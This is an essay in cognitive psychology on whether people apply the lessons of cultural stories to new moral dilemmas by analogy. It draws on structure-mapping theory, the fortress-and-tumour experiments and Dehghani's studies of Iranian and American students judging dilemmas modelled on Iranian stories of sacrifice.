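# Cultural stories as a source of moral reasoning, and the part analogy plays

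## How a story's lesson could reach a new situation

Cultural narratives are stories that most members of a culture know and retell, such as folk tales, religious stories and national legends. Many societies use them to teach right conduct, though many of the stories describe events that few listeners will ever face. The Good Samaritan finds a man whom robbers have left half dead, King Solomon has to decide which of two women is a baby's mother, and Aesop's characters are mostly animals. Parents, preachers and teachers still pass the stories on, presumably because they expect them to bear on ordinary conduct, such as how a child shares a toy or how an adult treats a colleague. *Moral transfer* means applying a story's lesson to a situation that the story did not describe. How often people do this, and how they do it, are empirical questions.

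A story's lesson could reach a new situation by analogy. A person facing a dilemma remembers a story, works out which parts of it correspond to which parts of the dilemma, and applies the story's conclusion. Stories might also influence people in other ways. Someone who grew up hearing about generous people might come to like generosity in general, without recalling any particular story when making a choice. A story might change how its hearers feel about a group of people, or let them know what their neighbours approve of. Analogy requires more specific steps from the hearer than any of these, and since about 1980 psychologists have studied how often people complete them.

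### The claim about uncommon situations

In *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making* (2009), Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues argued that people learn some elements of moral reasoning best from narratives, because the relevant situations seldom come up in daily life. In their view, a culture's great stories stay in long-term memory whether or not the hearer ever encounters anything like them, and their values then affect how the hearer reasons.

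The claim that stories teach some things best has some merit. Nobody can learn by practice when to give up a livelihood or a life for someone else, since the occasion may come once or never and mistakes are serious. A story describes such a case and how it turned out. But Dehghani and colleagues make the claim in a few lines and do not test it. A test would have to compare stories with other ways of teaching the same thing, such as a plain rule. They instead looked for signs that people apply stories by analogy, in experiments where Iranian and American students judged dilemmas modelled on Iranian stories. They also cite Prasad's ethnographic work in Sringeri, in southern India, on how people reinterpret moral stories at every telling. That work supports the weaker claim that stories matter to moral life.

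The argument from rarity also depends on transfer more than it may seem to. If a hearer will never meet the situation in the story, the story can help only in different situations, and only if the hearer connects them to it.

Using a story's lesson can mean at least three things. The story might change a person's judgement about what someone in a given situation ought to do. It might change the person's behaviour, even when acting requires a sacrifice. Or it might leave the person able to state the lesson. Any of these can happen without the others. A reader of the Good Samaritan may say that the parable is about helping strangers and judge that a passer-by ought to stop for an injured man, yet still walk past one on the way to an appointment. Someone may also act on a story without being able to put its point into words. Dehghani and colleagues measured judgement by asking what a character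 should do. The laboratory studies of analogy described below mostly measured whether people could solve a puzzle or remember a story, so they are evidence about whether a lesson becomes available to a person at all, but little evidence about whether the person then lives by it.

### Structure-mapping theory, with a case from Islamic law

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the most influential account of how people draw analogies, structure-mapping theory, in the early 1980s. It distinguishes *surface similarity*, which is likeness in characters, objects and setting, from *structural similarity*, which is likeness in the relations that matter, such as who gives up what, for whom and why. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) illustrates the difference with comparisons to water. Milk is like water in both its properties and its behaviour. A gleaming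 glass tabletop is like water only in how it looks. Heat looks nothing like water but flows as water does, and only this comparison is an analogy in the strict sense.

An analogy is a one-to-one mapping from a known situation (the *base*, or base story) to a new one (the *target*). It implies that a system of relations among the objects in the base also holds among the objects in the target, whether or not the objects themselves are alike. Gentner's *systematicity principle* holds that people prefer to match connected relations, especially when a higher-order relation such as "causes" links them to one another. Two stories therefore need more than the same kinds of link to be analogous; the links must also connect corresponding events. Suppose A causes B and B causes C in one story, and these events are mapped to x, y and z in another. The mapping works if x causes y and y causes z, but not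 if x causes y and z causes x, although both versions contain two causes and three events.

A standard example from Islamic law shows the parts clearly. Many Muslim jurists extend rulings to new cases by a form of reasoning called *qiyas*, usually translated as "analogy". The Qur'an forbids wine, and the question arises whether a drink fermented from dates falls under the same ban. A jurist using qiyas reasons that wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, that the date drink also intoxicates, and that the ban therefore extends to it. The jurists' terms line up closely with the psychologists':

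| Element of qiyas | In the example | Nearest term in structure-mapping theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original case (*asl*) | Wine | Base |
| New case (*far'*) | Date drink | Target |
| Shared cause (*'illa*) | Intoxication | The relation that both cases share |
| Ruling (*hukm*) | Forbidden | The conclusion carried over |

In Gentner's account, the reasoning takes several steps. The first is *retrieval*, in which something about the date drink reminds the jurist of wine. The second is *mapping*, in which the jurist matches the date drink to wine, and its effect on the drinker to wine's effect. The grape and the date do not match, but the mapping does not require them to.

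The fact that wine intoxicates already has a match on the date side, but the prohibition it causes does not. In rough notation, the base contains CAUSE(intoxicates(wine), forbidden(wine)), and the target so far contains only intoxicates(date drink). Replacing "wine" with "date drink" throughout gives the missing fact, forbidden(date drink). This is a *candidate inference*, a conclusion carried over from the base to the target once the two are mapped. It is only a candidate because the mapping does not guarantee that it is true.

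So the last necessary step is *evaluation*. The jurist has to ask whether intoxication really is the reason for the ban, and whether anything about the date drink defeats the inference. Unfermented grape juice shares its fruit, its colour and perhaps its jug with wine, so it may remind someone of wine more readily than a date drink would, but it lacks the one relation the ruling depends on. Gentner and colleagues add two optional steps. The reasoner may have to adapt the inference to fit the target, and may keep the common pattern for later use. That pattern, without the details of either case, is called a *schema*. In this example, the schema is "whatever intoxicates is forbidden".

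Twelver Shia jurists, whose school predominates in Iran, largely reject qiyas. They usually object that a person who infers God's reason for a ruling may infer wrongly, though many accept extending a ruling to a new case when the text itself states the reason. Any analogy has this weakness, because it depends on picking out the right relation. But the objection concerns how jurists may derive law and does not settle how people think when a dilemma reminds them of a story, so the Iranian students in the 2009 experiments might still reason by analogy in everyday life.

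### The fortress and the tumour

In the wine example, the jurist is looking for a precedent. Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) provides the classic evidence on whether people notice an analogy when nobody has told them to look for one. It used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A high-intensity ray will destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue it passes through on the way. At low intensity, the ray harms neither. The task is to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. A good solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People rarely find it. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants did, and both had prompting.

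Before some of their participants saw this puzzle, Gick and Holyoak had them read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all of them mined so that a small party can pass safely and a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress. He divides it into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. Army corresponds to rays, fortress to tumour, and division and convergence to the same manoeuvre in the clinic. (The match is imperfect, since the general is partly protecting his own troops while the doctor is protecting the surroundings. A later replication by the psychologist Mark Keane that addressed the flaw produced much the same results.)

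The results depend on whether participants received a hint that the story might help:

| What participants had before or during the puzzle | Share who produced the converging-rays solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Story to hand, with hint | 76% of 47 |
| Story memorised along with two unrelated stories, with hint | 92% of 12 |
| Story memorised along with two unrelated stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
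| Story memorised alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| Story memorised between two attempts at the puzzle, no hint | 35% of 20 |

The third and fourth rows matter most. Both groups had memorised the fortress story minutes earlier and remembered it equally well, recalling on average about 32 and 34 of its 43 component statements. They differed only in whether their instructions included a one-sentence hint. Even the 20 per cent may overstate the success of the group without a hint, because two of the three participants who succeeded gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. The samples were small, but the effect was very large, and Bauernschmidt also found that the hint helped in a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. When Gick and Holyoak dropped the unrelated stories, more participants solved the puzzle unaided, but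 the difference was not statistically reliable. In the two groups who learned only the fortress story, the share of solvers still rose from 43 to 76 per cent after the hint.

These participants therefore remembered the story and could reason from it, but they did not think of it without a hint. The hint was only that the story might help with the puzzle, with no explanation of how the two corresponded. Moral teaching often includes such hints. A parent who says "remember the story about…" to a quarrelling child, or a preacher who ties a parable to the week's news, brings the story to mind for the hearer, which is the step that laboratory participants most often miss. What hearers do after such a reminder is not evidence of what they would do alone.

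In one variant of the story, the general marches his men down the same roads in the same small groups, but to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. The solution is worded almost identically, but the problem is different. With a hint, 49 per cent of participants who read this version solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 76 per cent of those who read the attack version. The fit between the two problems made a difference, so people were evidently doing more than copying an action from one text to another.

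However, participants who had read the attack story proposed fewer alternative solutions than those who had read nothing, an average of 1.17 against 2.12. Only 2 per cent suggested protecting or desensitising the healthy tissue, against 28 per cent of those without a story. In an earlier experiment, one group read a version in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines. In that group, 80 per cent proposed some form of operation on the patient, although the puzzle rules operations out, compared with 43 per cent in the other groups. Each group had only ten people, and participants were told to mention even ideas they later rejected. Still, a remembered story seems able to keep people from thinking of other ideas and to lead them to a conclusion that does not fit, and nothing in the mechanism suggests that moral stories would be different.

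### What brings a story to mind

People often fail to think of a useful story, and Gentner and colleagues' 1993 experiments examined what does remind them of one. The experiments were designed to separate the similarities that trigger a memory from those that make a good argument. In one experiment, participants read 32 short stories, most of which had planned counterparts in a second set. About a week later they read the second set and wrote down any story from the first that came to mind. They or other participants also rated how sound each pairing was, meaning how well one could infer what happens in one story from the other.

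In the best-known item, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She flies down and offers him some of her own, and he is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. One of the new stories has the same plot but different characters. A small country with advanced computers comes under a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell the attacker some of its computers, and receives a promise of peace. Another story has similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise, and he later kills her with an arrow fitted with them.

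The experimenters did not write these stories as moral tales, but the stories illustrate the difficulty. Karla's story and the story of the country have the same lesson, that generosity can disarm an enemy. Yet people are reminded of Karla by the story of the eagle instead, even though its lesson is nearly the opposite.

The reminding task in the second experiment had 36 participants and used four kinds of new story. All four kinds shared individual events with the original, such as an attack or a gift.

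| What else the new story shared with the original | Originals recalled | Soundness of the match (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters only | 53% | 2.70 |
| Plot only | 12% | 4.16 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 |

Shared characters made a reminder roughly five times as likely, while a shared plot raised soundness by about a point and a half. Neither made a reliable difference to the other measure. As Gentner and colleagues put it, the matches people get from memory differ from the matches they want.

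A fourth experiment suggests that participants had taken in the plots, but that a matching plot alone did not bring them to mind. A week after reading the originals, participants chose which of two new stories better matched one they had read. When both candidates had the right characters, they picked the one with the right plot 82 per cent of the time, so the plot was in memory. When neither candidate had the right characters, they did so 55 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

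The evidence on how strongly surface likeness dominates retrieval is more mixed than the table suggests. In the first of the 1993 experiments, students at MIT recalled 44 per cent of the original stories when the new ones shared only the plot. That is below the 78 per cent for shared characters but far above the 12 per cent in the second experiment. In 1987, Holyoak and Koh used variants of the tumour puzzle and found that surface and structural likeness contributed about equally to spontaneous reminding. Gentner and colleagues suspect that studies of puzzle-solving understate the surface effect, because people may discard a useless reminder before reporting it. Nobody in this debate disputes that surface likeness matters a good deal for retrieval, or that structure governs how people use a story once they have it in mind.

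A person may therefore know exactly the right moral story and never think of it. Someone brought up on the Good Samaritan will probably remember it on seeing an injured traveller on a country road. The same person may well not remember it when everyone else is ignoring a struggling colleague from a rival department, although this situation is more likely to arise and has much the same structure. A story may also come to mind because its characters resemble the people involved, even though its lesson is wrong for the situation. The soundness ratings show that people can recognise such a mismatch when they compare two stories at leisure, but they may not stop to compare in the middle of a real dilemma.

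### Why memory might work this way

To explain the gap, Gentner and colleagues propose a computational model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". They assume that the mind searches memory in two stages, first with little computation and then more carefully.

The first stage uses each stored story's *content vector*, a list of the concepts in the story and how often each occurs. The program scores a story by multiplying its count for each concept by the new situation's count for the same concept, then adding up the products. Only the best-scoring story and any others within 10 per cent of its score go on to the next stage. The calculation is quick enough to run over a very large memory, but it ignores who did what to whom, so "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" have identical content vectors.

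The second stage runs the full comparison of structure on the few stories left from the first, using a program called the Structure-Mapping Engine. It starts with every possible match between single elements, including matches that conflict. It then combines them into larger sets in which each element has only one partner, and gives higher scores to sets connected by deep relations such as causes. It also produces the candidate inferences. Because the program builds up from small matches, it does not need to be given the point of a story beforehand.

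The model's first stage will often screen out a good moral precedent with unfamiliar characters before it reaches the part of the system that could recognise its relevance. Gentner and colleagues tested the model on 36 stories in nine sets, using the nine original stories as prompts. It most often retrieved stories that shared both characters and plot with the prompt, then those that shared only characters, then those that shared only plot. Human participants showed the same order. This supports the model only modestly, because the researchers encoded the stories by hand and compared only the order of the results, and because the program always retrieves something, which people do not. The model is useful here mainly because it shows that one system can combine poor retrieval with good judgement.

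### When people do see past the surface

Two of the known exceptions to this discouraging pattern are well supported, and the first is expertise. Novick (1988) found that expert mathematics students were more likely than novices to recall an earlier problem with the same structure as a new one. When a problem that only looked similar came to mind, the experts were quicker to reject it. In MAC/FAC's terms, experts describe their material with a consistent set of relational concepts. Those concepts then appear in the content vectors, so even the first stage, which takes little computation, can detect them. The jurist considering a date drink is an expert in this sense, trained to describe cases by the reason behind the ruling. Children also shift their attention from surface features towards structure as they grow older.

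The second exception is comparison. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, returned to the tumour puzzle and first tried to make a single story more useful by asking participants to summarise it, or by adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. None of this helped much, but giving participants two analogous stories did help. According to the summary by Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people who had read two stories solved the puzzle more often than people who had read one, both before and after the hint, and participants who had formed a better schema were more likely to solve it. The weak effect of stating the principle matters for fables, because they often end with one. A listener may be able to repeat the moral of a single tale and still not think of it when it applies.

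Reading two stories is not enough, however. Catrambone and Holyoak found that participants retrieved more only when they had to compare the two. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found the same in people learning to negotiate. Comparing two cases worked markedly better than studying the same cases separately, and more support for the comparison brought more transfer. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparison during learning as the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer, and note that the evidence for some other methods is inconsistent. Comparison probably helps because it makes the cases' common structure stand out, so the learner remembers something closer to a schema than to a particular story.

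Thinking about the meaning of a saying may have a similar effect. In a 1987 experiment by Schumacher and Gentner, people who wrote out the meaning of each proverb in a list later retrieved more of them by structure than people who only read the proverbs or rated how clever they were. A shared name for a pattern may help too, though Gentner and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. Many fables have given us such names. An English speaker who knows the phrase "sour grapes" has a short label for belittling something after wanting it and failing to get it, and may notice that pattern in situations that look nothing like the fable.

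These exceptions give some reason to expect cultural stories to carry over to new situations better than the fortress story, which participants encountered once, from a stranger in a laboratory. People hear their own culture's stories many times over the years, in different versions and often with commentary, which is closer to the conditions under which people form schemas. Dehghani and colleagues conjecture that repetition, schematisation and the importance of the stories explain why Iranian participants recalled national stories at rates far above those usual in laboratory studies. If they are right, retelling a story may make it easier to recall in a relevant new situation, even if it also makes the story seem worn out.

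## Three Iranian stories of sacrifice, tested on Iranian and American students

The fortress story and the tale of Karla the hawk were new to the people who read them in the laboratory. Dehghani and colleagues came closer to ordinary life by using stories that their Iranian participants had probably known since childhood. During the experiments, participants read only a new dilemma, which resembled one of these stories to varying degrees. They said what its main character should do, and then whether it reminded them of any story. The 2009 conference paper covers two stories. Dehghani's doctoral dissertation, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), adds a third and gives fuller results.

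### The stories and their altered versions

To choose the stories, the researchers asked 199 Iranians in an online pilot for the top ten cultural and moral stories they could think of. They kept the stories named most often, except religious and political ones, and all of those left praised sacrifice. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a participant who applies the story and one who simply admires sacrifice will often give the same answer. Including a story whose hero rightly refuses to make a sacrifice would have helped to distinguish these two kinds of participant.

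Pourya Vali is a famous wrestler who never loses. On the morning of a match against a young athlete from another province, he goes to a mosque and overhears the athlete's mother praying for her son to win so that he can buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali decides that the young man needs the money more than he does, and he loses on purpose.

Hossein Fahmideh is a boy who has sneaked into the army during the Iran–Iraq war. A column of Iraqi tanks is about to destroy part of the city where he is fighting. He could run to warn his commander and save his own life, but he takes a grenade from a nearby body, pulls the pin and jumps under a tank. His death stops the advance. The story is more political than the selection rule suggests. Dehghani and colleagues mention that the media publicise it heavily and that the boy's picture is on an Iranian banknote.

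The third story is about a farmer called Dehghan Fadakar in Persian, roughly "the self-sacrificing farmer". Walking home with an oil lamp, he sees that a landslide has covered a railway line just outside a tunnel. Then he sees a train coming. He could run to the station and tell the manager, but instead he sets fire to his coat, stands in the train's path to signal to it, and saves the people on board. All Iranian children read this story in their third-grade schoolbook.

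Dehghani wrote several versions of each story, changing the surface, the structure, or both. For two of the stories, he also changed the *sacred value* at stake, a value people refuse to trade for ordinary gains.

| Version | Wrestler | Boy soldier | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changed | A ping-pong champion; his rival needs the prize money to get married | The war between Bosnians and Serbs; buses carrying soldiers; a mine | A man with a flashlight; an earthquake, a collapsed bridge and a bus |
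| Structure changed | The mother wants the prize to buy herself expensive clothes | The commander, once warned, will order other units to strike the tanks | The station manager can reroute the train; standing on the tracks brings fame and perhaps a cash prize |
| Both changed | Ping-pong and expensive clothes | Bosnian war and a strike by other units | Bus, flashlight, rerouting, fame and cash |
| Sacred value changed | The hero is now the challenger, and the champion's mother prays that her son will keep his status | A Serbian boy faces a Bosnian convoy | Not used |

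Dehghani took the central value of the wrestler's story to be a powerful person giving up status to help someone in need, and that of the boy soldier's story to be the defence of Muslim land. He expected that changing the value would disrupt the match with the original story, much as a structural change would.

The Iranian participants were 364 students at the University of Tehran or in their last year of high school, with an average age just under 19. They were compared with 48 undergraduates of about the same age at Northwestern University in Illinois. The Americans read translations with some details made more familiar, so Ali the wrestler might become Andrew the tennis player. Each participant read a randomly chosen version of a story. The same people seem to have answered all three dilemmas, because several Americans said one dilemma reminded them of another in the questionnaire.

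After choosing what the character should do, participants named any story the dilemma reminded them of, then listed similarities and differences between the story and the dilemma. Dehghani counted Iranians as reminded only if they named the original story. Because the Americans did not know the originals, he counted them as reminded if they named any story, including a film.

Dehghani calls the choice without sacrifice "utilitarian" because it brings the character the greatest benefit. The label is misleading, since utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally and might well tell a champion to give up one title so that a poorer man can buy a house. The choice without sacrifice is also not always selfish, since someone who runs to the station may also be trying to save the train.

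Dehghani made three predictions. Iranians would still draw the original story's conclusion when only the surface details had changed, but not when the structure had changed. Surface similarity would affect how often they were reminded of the story, and structural similarity might too, because people hear such stories repeatedly and in several forms. Americans would respond to all the versions alike.

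### The farmer and the train

The farmer story fitted the predictions best. All columns in the table except the third describe Iranians. The last column is calculated from Dehghani's figures by dividing the share who were reminded of the farmer and chose the risk by the share who were reminded of him at all. For the surface version, that is 77 divided by 88.

| Version | Iranians choosing to risk his life | Americans choosing to risk his life | Reminded, chose the risk | Reminded, chose the station | All who were reminded | Share choosing the risk among those reminded |
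|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changed | 83% | 46% | 77% | 11% | 88% | 88% |
| Structure changed | 56% | 37% | 56% | 42% | 98% | 57% |
| Both changed | 47% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 87% | 47% |

Nearly every Iranian named the farmer, but whether they followed his example depended on the situation. In the surface version, where a bus replaced the train and nothing else important changed, 88 per cent of those who thought of him said the man should risk his life. Only 57 per cent did when the manager could reroute the train and the risk offered fame and money. Among all Iranians, the share fell from its level in the surface version to 56 and 47 per cent in two other versions. Dehghani found both drops much too large to be due to chance.

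Iranians chose sacrifice 37 percentage points more often than Americans when only the surface of the story had changed, 19 points more often when the structure had changed, and about equally often when both had. The gap was widest where the original story fitted the dilemma best. This also suggests that Iranians were not simply more inclined to choose sacrifice, since they should then have chosen it more often in every version. However, each American figure comes from only about 16 people.

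In the surface version, about 15 Iranians (12 per cent of the group) did not name the farmer, and the table suggests that roughly half of them chose the risk. That is close to the American figure of 46 per cent and far below the 88 per cent among Iranians who did name him. In the version with both changes, about 46 or 47 per cent of Iranians chose the risk, whether or not they named the farmer. Reasoning by analogy would produce this pattern, since a remembered story should affect the choice when it fits and make little difference when it does not. This is probably the best evidence for analogy in the three experiments, but it depends on about 15 people and on percentages that Dehghani rounded.

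The reminders followed the usual laboratory pattern, in which surface similarity matters most. Iranians thought of the farmer more often when a story kept the train, tunnel and oil lamp (98 per cent) than when it did not (88 and 87 per cent). Dehghani suggests that surface details mattered more here because Iranians all know the same schoolbook version and few other stories compete with it in memory.

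Even the lowest of these rates is well above the usual rates in laboratory studies. Dehghani plausibly attributes this to the stories' importance and frequent repetition, but he also made only mild changes to their surface details. A man who stands in the road with a flashlight to stop a bus closely resembles a man who stands on the tracks with a lamp to stop a train. The laboratory stories about Karla the hawk and a small country with advanced computers have far less in common. The high rates show that Iranians know these stories very well, but not that they would think of the farmer when facing a dilemma such as whether to report a fault at work.

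### The wrestler and the boy soldier

The other two stories gave less tidy results.

| Story and version | Iranians choosing sacrifice | Americans choosing sacrifice | Reminded, chose sacrifice | Reminded, declined it | All who were reminded | Share choosing sacrifice among those reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, surface changed | 83% | 7% | 55% | 11% | 66% | 83% |
| Wrestler, structure changed | 65% | 0% | 36% | 20% | 56% | 64% |
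| Wrestler, both changed | 82% | 0% | 42% | 9% | 51% | 82% |
| Wrestler, sacred value changed | 68% | 0% | 33% | 10% | 43% | 77% |
| Boy soldier, surface changed | 50% | 33% | 47% | 46% | 93% | 51% |
| Boy soldier, structure changed | 32% | 17% | 30% | 52% | 82% | 37% |
| Boy soldier, both changed | 45% | 25% | 35% | 42% | 77% | 45% |
| Boy soldier, sacred value changed | 30% | 22% | 29% | 61% | 90% | 32% |

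As Dehghani predicted, fewer Iranians chose sacrifice when he changed the structure or the sacred value than when he changed only the surface. The drop after a structural change was 18 percentage points in both stories. Being reminded of the original story did not depend mainly on surface details here. Slightly more Iranians named it when only the surface had changed than when only the structure had, though neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

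The results for the versions with both changes did not fit the prediction. These versions included the structural change that was supposed to block the lesson, but 82 per cent of Iranians still wanted the ping-pong champion to lose so that his rival's mother could have expensive clothes. When the champion was a wrestler and the mother wanted the same clothes, only 65 per cent wanted him to lose. In the war story, too, the results for the version with both changes were much closer to those for the surface version than to those for the structural one.

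Dehghani attributes this to other stories that competed with the originals. Iranian culture has several tales like that of Pourya Vali, and many participants who read the ping-pong dilemma with the expensive clothes thought of a story about another wrestler or a running match. These tales also praise sacrifice, so they could have led to the same choice. Among Iranians who chose sacrifice, 31 per cent named some other story when both features had changed, compared with 12 per cent when only the surface had. For Hossein, Dehghani points to religious stories with the same theme, such as that of Ashura, the day on which Shia Muslims mourn the killing of Muhammad's grandson Husayn. In that case, the difference in how often participants named other stories was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

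Competition from other stories is a reasonable explanation, but it cannot easily account for the choices of people who named Pourya Vali himself. Of these participants, 82 per cent chose sacrifice when both features had changed, but only 64 per cent did when the structure alone had changed. Both groups had the same story in mind and met the same structural obstacle, a mother who wanted expensive clothes. The war story has a smaller gap in the same direction, 45 per cent against 37. Dehghani also suggests that several stories might blend in memory, and someone who named Pourya Vali might have had another story in mind as well. But this makes the theory harder to test, since almost any choice could then come from some mixture of stories.

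A close surface match might instead make a structural difference stand out. A reader who sees a wrestler, a mosque and a praying mother is likely to expect Pourya Vali's story, and may be struck when the mother asks for new clothes. The contrast would be weaker in a story with ping-pong and a walk outside the stadium. This is speculation, and the farmer story counts against it, because the version of that story with both changes produced the fewest sacrifices.

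A more basic difficulty is that, in three of the four versions, people who named the wrestler Pourya Vali chose sacrifice at nearly the same rate as those who did not. If the memory of him led people to choose sacrifice, those who named him should have chosen it more often. In the surface version, 83 per cent of those who named him chose sacrifice, compared with about 82 per cent of the rest. The figures were 64 and about 66 per cent after the structural change, and 82 and about 82 per cent with both changes. The rates differed only in the version with the changed sacred value, where they were 77 and about 61 per cent.

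Some of those who did not name Pourya Vali had thought of another story about sacrifice, and others may have absorbed a general pattern from many stories without recalling any of them. A person might feel that the strong should give way to the needy partly because of Pourya Vali's story, yet not think of him when reading about ping-pong. Stories would still have influenced their moral judgement, but this looks more like applying a general value learned from stories than drawing an analogy with a particular one, and these figures do not show which of the two happened.

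Hossein's story shows that people can think of a story without being persuaded by it. Between 77 and 93 per cent of Iranian participants thought of him, depending on the version, but at most half said that the boy in the dilemma should die. Even when only the surface details had changed, those who thought of Hossein split almost evenly. Dying under a bus is a much greater sacrifice than losing a match, and participants may have been reluctant to ask it of a boy. They may also have admired Hossein without thinking that others should copy him.

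The wording of the answer sheet may also have pushed some people away from the safe option. The dilemma describes that option as running to inform the commander, but the answer sheet labelled it "Run away", which could have made it look cowardly. Every version used the same label, so it should not have produced the differences between versions, but it makes the overall level of sacrifice hard to interpret.

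### Did the stories cause the choices?

People were randomly assigned a version to read, so any differences in responses between versions that are larger than chance would produce must come from what the versions said. Random assignment does not show that these differences arose because people compared the version they read with a story they remembered. Dehghani offers evidence for that further claim, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

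One problem is that participants chose an action before they tried to think of a narrative. A person who had already decided that the man should stand in front of the bus might then have searched for a story and found the farmer, who did much the same. In that case the story would illustrate or justify the choice. Asking about stories first would have created a different problem, because it would have prompted everyone to look for an analogy, as the hint did in the fortress experiments. A fairer test would randomize the order. If naming the story first increased sacrifice in the versions that fitted it but not in the others, this would be good evidence that the story affected the choice.

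The order also matters for the best result in the farmer story. In the surface version, Iranians who sent the man to the station named the farmer less often than those who had him risk his life, about 65 per cent compared with 93 per cent. Perhaps they chose the station because they had not thought of the farmer. But someone who has just rejected the hero's course also has some reason not to mention him. That reason is weaker in the structural version, because the person can name the farmer and point out that he was not after money. On either account, people who chose the station would name the farmer less often in the surface version than in the others.

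Some participants may also have looked for a familiar story before choosing in the second or third dilemma. If they answered the three dilemmas in sequence, they would have learned from the first set of questions that the researchers were interested in narratives.

A more serious problem is that the structural changes altered the merits of the options. Someone who has never heard of Pourya Vali can see that a house is a better reason to lose a match than expensive clothes. If the commander will order a strike on the tanks once he is warned, the boy does not need to die to save the city. And if the station manager can reroute the train, there is much less reason to stand in front of it. Sensible people might therefore choose sacrifice less often in the changed versions without thinking of any story.

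The changes to the sacred value have a similar weakness. Iranian participants might care less about whether the boy succeeds when he is a Serb attacking Bosnian Muslims than when the dilemma doesn't say which side he is on. Sympathy for fellow Muslims would be enough to reduce the number who want the Serbian boy to die for his cause, whether or not they thought of Hossein.

This problem is hard to avoid in any study of moral analogy. The relations that give a moral story its structure also matter to someone who thinks about the dilemma directly, so a change that makes the dilemma less like the story will tend to change the reasons for acting as well. The laboratory studies of puzzles had less trouble with this, since most people need a story to find the converging-rays solution but have some opinion about dying to stop a train without one.

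For this reason the argument depends heavily on the Americans, who did not know the stories. If the merits of the options explained the results, Americans should also have chosen sacrifice less often after the structural changes. Dehghani found no significant differences among their versions of any of the three stories. But each version had only a few American readers, about 12 for the wrestler and war stories and about 16 for the farmer story. If Americans really had the same drop as Iranians in the farmer story, from 83 to 56 per cent, a test with groups of 16 would have detected it less than half the time. For the war story's drop from 50 to 32 per cent, a test with groups of 12 would have done so only about one time in seven.

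Among the Americans, only 7 per cent (about one person) chose to lose the match in the surface version of the wrestler story, and nobody did in the other three versions. Since almost no one thought the player should lose even for a good reason, we can't tell from their answers whether fewer would have chosen to lose for a worse one.

The war story seems to support the theory less well. When the structure changed, American choices of sacrifice fell from 33 to 17 per cent, almost the same number of percentage points as the Iranian fall from 50 to 32. Both groups chose sacrifice more often after both changes than after the structural change alone. A dozen people per version are too few to establish that the two groups responded alike, and the American pattern may be chance. But it is what we would expect if both groups were mostly weighing the situation described. The farmer story remains the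 clearest case in which the groups differed in how their choices varied between versions, and not just in how often they chose sacrifice.

Dehghani anticipated the objection about sample size and reported a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study is to detect an effect. He concluded that, even with as many Americans as Iranians, the chance of detecting in the Americans every difference found among the Iranians would have been below 2.5 per cent for the wrestler story, 10 per cent for the war story and 5 per cent for the farmer story. Such a calculation requires an assumption about how Americans would respond. If Dehghani used the percentages he had observed, which seems likely, he assumed that a dozen people per version were enough to make them roughly accurate, which was the point in doubt. The chance of detecting every difference can also be small even when some of the differences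 are real.

He also found significant differences between Iranians and Americans in the overall trend of their answers, and another calculation suggested that these differences would remain if the groups were the same size. This is better evidence that the groups differed in some way. But in the four versions of the war story, Iranians chose sacrifice more often than Americans by 17, 15, 20 and 8 percentage points. The main difference there seems to be that Iranians favoured sacrifice more in general, which they could do without drawing an analogy with Hossein.

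Iranians and Americans also differ in many ways besides the stories they know, including religion, schooling, recent experience of war and attitudes to sport. Dehghani acknowledges that Americans may have refused to lose the match because they valued playing by the rules. Many sports fans would call a deliberate loss cheating. If so, the gap between 83 and 7 per cent may reflect attitudes to fair play more than unfamiliarity with the story of Pourya Vali.

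He suggests that Americans chose sacrifice more often in the war and farmer stories partly because these reminded them of more stories, including films such as *Iron Man* and *Saving Private Ryan*. This explanation is weak because few of them thought of a film. Of the 18 Americans who named a story for the war dilemma, 12 named another dilemma from the experiment and six named a film. Five named a film for the farmer story. The simplest explanation is that saving lives is a better reason for sacrifice than pleasing a rival's mother.

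### The similarities and differences that participants reported

Dehghani considers the possibility that general values, not the stories, explain the participants' choices. His main reply is that the Iranians' choices matched what they wrote about the original stories. He sorted their comments into structural ones, about relations or functions, and surface ones, about attributes.

| Iranians who reported… | Wrestler | Boy soldier | Farmer |
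|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarities: share choosing sacrifice | 92% | 62% | 80% |
| Structural differences: share choosing sacrifice | 29% | 14% | 42% |

In all three stories, people who saw that the dilemma had the same structure as the story usually chose as the hero did, and those who noted a structural difference usually did not. Participants who declined the sacrifice mentioned structural differences far more often than surface ones. In the farmer story, 86 per cent of them mentioned a structural difference and 9 per cent a surface difference. Dehghani concludes that even these participants mostly reasoned from the story, but judged that the differences meant its lesson did not apply.

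This reply is stronger than the power analysis. It shows that many Iranians could compare a dilemma with a story they had not read for the experiment and pick out the morally important differences. A participant who says that the farmer acted to save people, while the man in the dilemma might be after a prize, has noticed a difference in motive. Admiration for sacrifice alone would not produce comments like that.

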